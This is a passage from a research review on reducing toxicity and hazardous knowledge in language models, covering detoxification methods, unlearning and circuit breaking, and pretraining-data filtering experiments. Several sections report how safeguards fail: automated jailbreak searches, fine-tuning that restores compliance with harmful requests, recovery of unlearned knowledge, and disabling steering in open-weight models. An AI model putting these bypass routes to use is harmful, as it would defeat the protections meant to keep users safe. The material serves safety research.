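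### Five ways to detoxify GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues compared five methods on the small GPT-2. Two of them train the model further. One uses web pages with very low toxicity scores. The other uses pages that each begin with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker, and the researchers then put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.

The other three methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and change how the software generates text. A blocklist sets the probability of listed swear words and slurs to zero, using the same list that C4's creators used to discard web pages. Vocabulary shifting makes words associated with harmless text more likely. Guided decoding applies a classifier to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and adjusts them at each step to make the text less toxic.

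| Toxicity probability | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training with markers | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Blocklist | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Guided decoding | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

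Guided decoding has the best scores, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues used a tenth of the prompts and sampled only 10 continuations for each, compared with 25 for the other methods. A 0.17 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 10 corresponds to a probability between 0.17 and 1 − 0.83^2.5 = 0.37 in 25, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. Guided decoding may therefore have done no better than further training on non-toxic text.

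With every word on the blocklist forbidden, the number of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text fell by only about a tenth. The model had evidently learned to produce abusive text without those words, so deleting them could not remove all of its toxicity.

None of the methods was fully reliable. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

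### Newer detoxification methods

In their 2026 replication, Surana and colleagues tested a method called DExperts, which combines the small GPT-2 with two copies of it. One copy, the expert, has trained further on non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. The software chooses each token with a probability proportional to

P(base) × [P(expert) / P(anti-expert)]^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that GPT-2 gives a slur a probability of 3%, the expert gives it 1% and the anti-expert 10%. With α = 1.5, the value used in the study, the slur's weight falls from 3% to about 0.1% before rescaling.

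In tests by Surana and colleagues, DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, but took about ten times as long as GPT-2 alone. On prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of continuations with DExperts were toxic. The researchers conclude that the method is weaker against implicit hate, but they don't report GPT-2's toxicity rate on the ToxiGen prompts without DExperts, so the size of the improvement there is unknown. The true rate with DExperts is probably above 1.5%, because they scored the text with Perspective API, which misses most veiled abuse.

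The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts does not extend to harder prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested DExperts on a larger GPT-2 with 1,199 prompts that are especially likely to draw abuse. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in three attempts fell only from 63.9% to 56.2%. The experiment used a very low temperature, which may have made the steering less effective.

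Their own method, TIDE, reduced the share to 0.3%. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers. TIDE makes small random changes to those numbers, generates text, scores the text for toxicity, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the score. It stops once the score is below 0.5, which takes about three rounds on average. The same classifier, Perspective API, guided the search and graded the result, which partly explains the near-zero rate. When a different classifier graded the output, TIDE still did better than competing methods at similar fluency.

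TIDE does not change the model's parameters, and the altered numbers still correspond to the original words of the prompt. A model can therefore have a toxicity score near zero and still retain everything it learned in training.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that steering and post-training cannot fully remove toxicity that a model has already learned, and that developers should clean the training text instead. They used a language model to rewrite a collection of hate speech, removing the abuse while keeping as much of the meaning as possible, and trained four existing base models further on the rewritten text. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the kinds of prejudice that the rewritten text covered.

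This is a strong result, but it doesn't test clean pretraining, because all four models had already learned from ordinary web text. The training also made GPT-2 XL's output less varied, as the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to length fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Some of the improvement may come from this loss of variety, because a model that writes almost the same thing in all 25 attempts will have a lower toxicity probability than a more varied model with the same average rate.

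### The cost to minority dialects

Most detoxification methods learn from text that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and mistakes in the labels carry over to the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in the medium-sized GPT-2. They calculated the model's perplexity separately on harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

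Guided decoding multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mention minorities. Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller one, and the strength of the steering can be adjusted. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English without steering, and nearly 400 times as high with strong steering.

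Xu and colleagues gave detoxified models the first halves of 100 tweets and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but its quality was generally lower, and the drop was larger when the prompt was in African American English. All of the detoxified models tended to change the subject on those prompts.

The researchers attribute this to biases in the training comments, the same ones that mislead toxicity classifiers. These biases steer the model away from harmless language as well as abuse. A fall in toxicity after such training is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the model had learned from toxic text. The study used early methods on GPT-2, and the damage may be quite different in current assistants, whose developers use other data and methods.

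### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of the medium-sized GPT-2 that promote toxic words, and checked what happened to them in post-training. As the model processes a text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, x, from which the model finally calculates the probabilities of the next token. One part of each layer adds

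Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

When x resembles kᵢ, the activation mᵢ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of the vector vᵢ. Otherwise, σ makes mᵢ close to zero. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 pairs of kᵢ and vᵢ in each of its 24 layers.

Lee and colleagues found the toxic vectors by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final activations, then looking for vectors vᵢ that point in the same direction as the classifier's own vector. Some make swear words more likely, and others insults such as "idiots" or "losers". Subtracting one of them during generation reduced average toxicity on 1,199 difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

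The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, each pair had a harmless continuation, which was preferred, and a toxic one. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted x away from the toxic detectors, so the model activated them less. When the researchers made seven of these detectors more sensitive, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

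A follow-up that Lee co-wrote, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found that this explanation was incomplete. The researchers took four untreated models and set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors to their values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by silencing those vectors, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the text away from toxicity and the others pushed it towards toxicity, with a small net reduction.

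The correction changes the account of how DPO works, but it supports the view that DPO suppresses toxicity without deleting it. The vectors in all four models remained almost identical. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO is designed to discourage large departures from the original model. Their finding therefore does not rule out that another kind of training could remove more.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

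Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP, their test of hazardous knowledge. The first version, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), starts by estimating a direction h in the model's activations that represents a lack of expertise. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", h is the activations for "You are a novice at penetration testing" minus those for "You are an expert at penetration testing".

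Let M(x) be the activations, at one chosen layer, of the model in training when it reads a text x, and M₀(x) those of a frozen copy of the original. CUT uses two losses:

forget loss = average over hazardous texts of ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary texts of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text a set distance, c, towards those of a novice. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text unchanged. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, so a higher α protects general abilities but weakens unlearning.

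Li and colleagues used the papers that the biology questions were based on as hazardous texts, along with passages for cyber security from the code-sharing site GitHub. They took the ordinary texts from Wikipedia. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

| Accuracy | Biology (WMDP) | Cyber security (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
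|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB, an older method | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on general knowledge questions. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

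Overall scores fell only slightly, but they fell further in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and computer science, but did much worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, which are introductory and mostly harmless. The retain loss used general Wikipedia text, which contains little information about how hazardous virology differs from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them because texts so close to the hazardous ones tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

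Two checks tested whether the unlearned model was merely withholding answers. In the first, a simple classifier trained to read the right answer from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. The second repeated the automated search that had made Yi-34B answer two questions it refused. The search had taken fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model was still writing gibberish.

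A novice would probably give a vague or wrong answer in normal English, not gibberish. The test scores also suggest disruption more than ignorance. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still choose the longest option, which scores 46% on a slightly shorter version of the test. Zephyr-7B scored only 29.3% after CUT. Either it had never relied on such clues, or it could no longer process the questions properly.

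Li and colleagues later replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and most later studies that cite their method mean this version. Like CUT, RMU has a forget loss and a retain loss, but its forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large multiple of a fixed random direction instead of towards a novice's activations. Since a random direction contains no information about expertise, RMU's success suggests that CUT, too, may have worked mainly by scrambling the model's activations on certain subjects.

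Circuit breaking extends the same idea from hazardous facts to harmful answers in general. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations on harmful answers became perpendicular to those of the original model, while a retain loss preserved their activations on ordinary text. As a result, a model's processing breaks down when it starts to write a harmful answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant complied with harmful requests 38.1% of the time before this training and 3.8% after it, averaged over ten test conditions, nine of which involved attempts to get around its safeguards. Its score on a test of general conversation hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues later compared circuit breaking with filtering the pretraining data.

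### Where the toxicity and the knowledge sit

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, applied RMU and circuit breaking to toxicity and compared them with DPO and a new method, REPO. For REPO, they attached a small classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the model's activations at each token. They then trained the model to make the classifier fail, while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

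| Average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.412 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |

The two methods designed for hazardous knowledge and harmful answers removed much less toxicity than DPO did. Sepahvand and colleagues adapted them to a new purpose and may not have found the best settings, but the result is plausible. Hazardous biology has its own vocabulary, so training can single out the activations that go with it, whereas abuse can occur in a text about anything. The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model's tendency towards abuse depends on small contributions from very many neurons.

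Hazardous knowledge is easier to isolate than toxicity, but it isn't separate from the rest of a model's scientific knowledge. CUT could not suppress dangerous virology knowledge without also damaging knowledge of introductory virology, so the two probably share much of their representation. CUT also changes the parameters of only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so anything the model had stored in the other 29 remained after unlearning.

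Sepahvand and colleagues cite research reporting that knowledge apparently removed by RMU and similar methods could often be restored. If so, much of it had remained in the parameters, and the low test scores showed only that the model could no longer use it. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 had likewise become inactive but were still present.

We would expect this persistence if pretraining leaves a lasting trace, and it counts against the idea that post-training erases whatever a base model has learned. It is weaker evidence about which documents left the trace. The vectors that Lee and colleagues found promote swear words and insults, which occur in novels and film subtitles as well as in hateful posts. A model trained without any hateful pages might have similar vectors, and we can't find out whether it would by modifying a finished model.

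## Pretraining experiments that vary toxic and biased text

The most direct way to test the effect of training data is to train models that differ only in their data. This is expensive, so the toxicity experiments used small models, with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Base models trained on more toxic text generally wrote more of it, but they were also better at recognising toxicity. In some experiments, the more toxic base model was the less toxic one after post-training.

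### Filtering out toxic documents

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4. They trained three more from scratch on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective API had scored above a threshold, then tested all four with RealToxicityPrompts.

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
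|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

On harmless prompts, the strictest filter reduced the toxicity probability by about 60%, somewhat more than further training GPT-2 on clean text did.

The results for the model trained on all of C4 also fit the idea that a base model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. In C4, 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus. Without a prompt, the model had a toxicity probability of 0.16, which means that about 0.7% of its passages were toxic, compared with 1.6% for GPT-2. With harmless prompts from the web, however, the two models were almost equally toxic.

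The filters removed far more than toxic text. The mildest one discarded 15% of the documents, and at most 4% of those scored 0.5 or more. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer removes everything that looks slightly rude or risky, not only abuse.

Even the model trained on the most strictly filtered data produced some text that Perspective scored as toxic. Part of this is classifier error. About 30% of the model's passages that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and human raters considered most of the high-scoring passages from the most heavily detoxified models harmless. Their ratings did confirm that filtering reduced toxicity overall. Some of the remaining toxicity may also be real, since a long document can contain an insult and still get a low score.

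With the strictest filter, the model predicted C4 text about as poorly as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on toxic ones. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxicity. A simple classifier that used its activations had an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78 (F1 combines precision and recall).

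*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off in a larger set of experiments with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered C4 and The Pile at several Perspective thresholds, and also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text. The models trained on the most strictly filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every dataset.

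Filtering C4 also affected questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Version of C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from having less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved the results. The differences are small, though, and some may be due to chance.

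Longpre and colleagues found that 24% of the text scored above 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues found only 0.6% of C4 documents at that level. The main reason for the gap is probably that Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the word blocklist, which had removed about a fifth of the text. Results from C4 therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

Another set of experiments removed one source at a time from The Pile. The model trained on all sources scored 45.4 for toxicity on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Removing books lowered this to 43.5 and removing OpenWebText lowered it to 42.1, though each made up only 7% of the data. Removing Wikipedia raised it to 49.4. The prompts come from OpenWebText, so a model trained without that source has seen less text like them. The effect of books is consistent with the high toxicity of GPT-1, which was trained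 on novels.

### Text about minorities, and swapped pronouns

Perspective often flags harmless text about minorities as abusive, so filtering training data with it should leave a model with less text about them to learn from. Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The model trained on unfiltered data predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss for female actors more. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

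The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Filtering toxic text can therefore enlarge an existing bias, as with the dialect, or create one that the original model did not have, as with the actors.

With tweets as prompts, the strictest filter reduced the toxicity probability from 0.72 to 0.22 for African American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for White-aligned English. Perspective therefore still rated the continuations of African American English as more toxic, but people who rated 100 continuations for each dialect saw no clear difference.

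These experiments changed the amount of toxic text, which is only indirectly related to stereotypes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, altered gendered text directly. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in roughly the last 7% of the training text, then used the altered text to finish training partly trained copies of Pythia models. The altered models favoured stereotyped pronouns less often than the originals in a test about occupations, and their general language ability hardly changed.

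This is direct evidence that gendered text in the corpus affects a model's gender bias, which the correlations between corpora and outputs could not establish. It is less clear that the models lost their stereotypes. A model that always chose "she" would match the stereotype for nurses but not for mechanics, so on a balanced test it would score 50%, the same as an unbiased model. The original models had also learned from ordinary text for more than nine tenths of their training, so the experiment cannot show how a model would behave if its whole corpus were balanced.

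### Adding text from 4chan

A filter changes both the amount of toxic text and the amount of other text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same portion of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

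The base models became more toxic, and better at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose from 0% to 20%. When Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic, those trained on some 4chan text did best.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more features of text than it has dimensions. If each feature corresponds to a direction, some directions must overlap. For a feature with the direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), they define its entanglement as

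E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

An entanglement of 0 means that the feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another feature. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)·M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions this is 0.43. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model of that size on artificial sequences, some of which they made rare. The rare sequences had higher entanglement than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of them. In a corpus with little abuse, toxicity may be one of the rare features.

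Steering pushes a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity, which also moves any feature whose direction overlaps with that one. A push of 10 units moves an unrelated feature by 8 if the overlap is 0.8, which may damage the text, but by only 1 if the overlap is 0.1.

To see whether something similar happens in a real language model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. On average, the classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it. The average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering used only the best 30. The classifiers do not measure entanglement directly, so the explanation is plausible but not proved for OLMo-1B.

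The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering or training damages the model.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
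| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| No 4chan, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

At the same steering strength, the 4chan model always ends up less toxic than the clean model, but steering also damages it more. A fairer comparison is between treatments that cause similar damage, here medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one. The 4chan model is then far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO gives a clearer result, because the 4chan model improves much more than the clean model on both tests with nearly the same loss.

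Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test had only 200 requests, so this 7.5-point difference could be due to chance.

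With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the pretraining data came from 4chan, and it rose again at higher shares. The best share could be quite different for another model. All the added abuse came from one forum, whose vocabulary and style may have made it easier for the model to separate from other text than abuse scattered across the web would be.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

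*Safety Pretraining* tried to keep the information in harmful documents without teaching models to imitate them. It scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the text. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the dangers or the historical context. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and child about racism. The language model turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles with a moral lesson.

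All the models then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared after the researchers trained them further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but can weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training |
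|---|---|
| All text, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | 8.4% |

The warning tags are special tokens that the researchers inserted at random at about 5% of positions in the remaining unsafe text. During generation, software can estimate how likely a tag is to come next and discard the riskiest half of the possible continuations. Adding tags only during instruction training was much less effective, with a compliance rate of about 30%.

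Training on the safest text alone made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The smaller, narrower corpus may also have contributed. The improvement came from the rewritten documents, refusals, moral lessons and warning tags, so the experiment is better evidence of what developers can add to a corpus than of what they should remove.

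O'Brien and colleagues later tested whether this kind of pretraining would also withstand deliberate attacks. They added various safeguards to the project's ordinary and filtered models, then trained both for 1,218 steps on examples of compliance with harmful requests. On average, the filtered models were only slightly harder to make harmful, and not consistently. They were especially vulnerable to prompts that contained a few examples of harmful answers. Both sets of models resisted some other attacks fairly well.

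The two results are compatible, since mathematics problems weaken refusals only by accident, while O'Brien and colleagues trained the models to comply. They suggest, as an explanation, that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against a propensity such as compliance.

### Toxic text that the model reads but does not learn to write

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the loss function instead of the text. Their method, SLUNG, gives each token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if a toxicity classifier considers the surrounding sentence risky and 0 if not. The loss for a document is

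L = −Σᵢ [lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · log p(xᵢ)]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the token after reading everything before it. Safe tokens have the usual next-token loss. For risky tokens, Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f:

- **Masked:** f = 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the token.
- **Unlikelihood:** f = log(1 − p(xᵢ)), so training makes the token less likely. A risky token with a probability of 90% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 3% adds only 0.03.

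In both versions the risky tokens stay in the text, and the model can use them to predict what follows. For example, a forum post might contain an insult followed by a moderator's warning. The masked loss doesn't train the model to predict the insult, but recognising the insult helps the model predict the warning.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's pretraining. They replaced about 5% of the text with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the developers' toxicity filter. Much of this text was harmless when scored sentence by sentence:

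| Reddit text | Tokens | Masked version | Unlikelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 97 million | Usual loss | Usual loss |
| Possibly toxic | 81 million | No loss | Usual loss |
| Definitely toxic | 34 million | No loss | Loss discourages the token |

They compared the two SLUNG models with three others: the original OLMo-1B, a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and a model trained only on its non-toxic sentences. The model trained normally on all the text produced by far the most toxic text. The original OLMo-1B produced the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the other three, and produced much less toxic text than the model trained normally on the same text.

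Training on the non-toxic sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from the abusive text and not from exposure to Reddit in general. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

The unlikelihood version was worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit text (perplexity of 17.9 versus 17.1), probably because discouraging toxic tokens also discouraged the casual style around them. Neither version did worse on the original pretraining data.

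In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as risky. The normally trained model gave a name in 34.3% of its answers, compared with 4.1% for the masked version and 1.5% for the unlikelihood version. The masked model still answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after normal training. So a model can learn about something while rarely naming it, though it learns somewhat less.

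The toxicity experiment covers only the end of pretraining, and by then OLMo-1B had already learned from web text that was filtered but still contained some abuse. It is still unknown whether a model trained this way from the start would be unable to write abuse or just less likely to.

### Whether the results conflict

Base models' output became less toxic when the two filtering studies removed toxic text, and more toxic when the studies with 4chan and Reddit added it. Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they kept the clean text the same. However, their model trained without 4chan still scored 31 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 46 for the one trained with 10% 4chan, so a model can produce some toxic text without training on extreme text.

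The studies also agree that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, although it makes the model more abusive. Writing and recognising abuse are different abilities, and SLUNG shows that training can encourage one more than the other.

The disagreement concerns what happens after post-training. The results favour filtering if a developer uses the base model as it is, but Li and colleagues' results favour keeping some toxic text if the developer plans to steer the model or train it with DPO. *Safety Pretraining* seems to support these results, but it measured compliance with harmful requests rather than abusive language, and a model can comply politely.

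Adding 4chan until it makes up a tenth of the data is also a much larger change than removing the 0.6% of C4 documents that Perspective rates as toxic. Li and colleagues did not test shares between 0% and 5%, the range that covers most practical decisions.

This approach has a further drawback for open-weight models. Steering happens while the model generates text, so anyone who runs the model can turn the steering off, leaving a base model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. This is less of a concern for a developer who controls access to the model.

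It is unclear how far these findings apply to current assistants, which are much larger and go through far more post-training. Larger models have more dimensions, so toxicity may overlap less with other features even when toxic text is rare in the training data, and adding more of it could help less.

### What filtering costs as computing power grows

Developers also filter text to make models more capable. Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality text improved most kinds of question answering, even though it left less training data. This filtering also made the models write more toxic text, so filtering for quality does not replace filtering for toxicity.

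The gain in ability may disappear with enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the mildest keeping half of the text and the strictest 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for repeated passes and measured the models' loss on three cleaner datasets.

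The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on text from most of the filters than on unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on unfiltered text. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better if its training data included added documents whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues think that a large enough model can keep useless patterns apart from useful ones, while a small model has to compromise between them.

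The larger the corpus, the more training a model needs before unfiltered data gives better results than filtered data. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, but ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would give better results than a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The samples were tiny compared with the full collection, so the estimate could be far off.

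The filters targeted text that was repetitive, not in English or unlike good examples, rather than toxic text, and they removed much more text than a typical toxicity filter does. The study therefore does not show that removing a few percent of pages for being abusive would make a large model less capable. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the most toxic 2% of C4 did no measurable harm.

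Mohri and colleagues also did not measure the text their models generated. A large model may learn from abusive pages without losing general ability and still produce abuse when a prompt resembles those pages. If the researchers are right about ability, developers with enough computing power will have less reason to filter for quality and will have to decide on safety grounds alone whether to remove toxic text.

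## Pretraining experiments that withhold hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against hazardous knowledge than against toxicity. Models trained without specialist biology text do much worse on questions about that biology but about as well on other tests. Further training generally restores the knowledge more slowly after filtering than after unlearning. Researchers disagree about how much protection filtering gives, because the computing time needed to restore the knowledge may cost less than $100.

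### Training without specialist biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the papers that accompany WMDP, the public test of proxy knowledge about weapons. They had a language model extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers. They then searched every document in the training corpus for the terms and sent those with two or more to a small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, which decided whether to remove them. About 92% of the documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

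The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the list flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions. The models trained on filtered data saw a little of their text more than once to reach the same total. The runs were done under a computing contract worth $476,000, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

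| Filter for the first 500 billion tokens | Filter for the last 50 billion | Biology, robust multiple-choice | Biology, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

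Chance is 25% on both biology tests. On the cloze test, where the four options never appear together, the strong filter removed the model's entire advantage over chance. On the multiple-choice test, it removed 7.6 of the 18 points above chance. Filtering did not consistently lower the general scores. The largest change was on a test of predicting a passage's last word, where scores ranged from 47% to 54% and every filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

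Models trained without the biology documents learned less of that biology than models trained with them, though all the models had the same design and the same amount of training. This is direct evidence for the second step of the causal claim, that a model learns the harmful content from the corpus.

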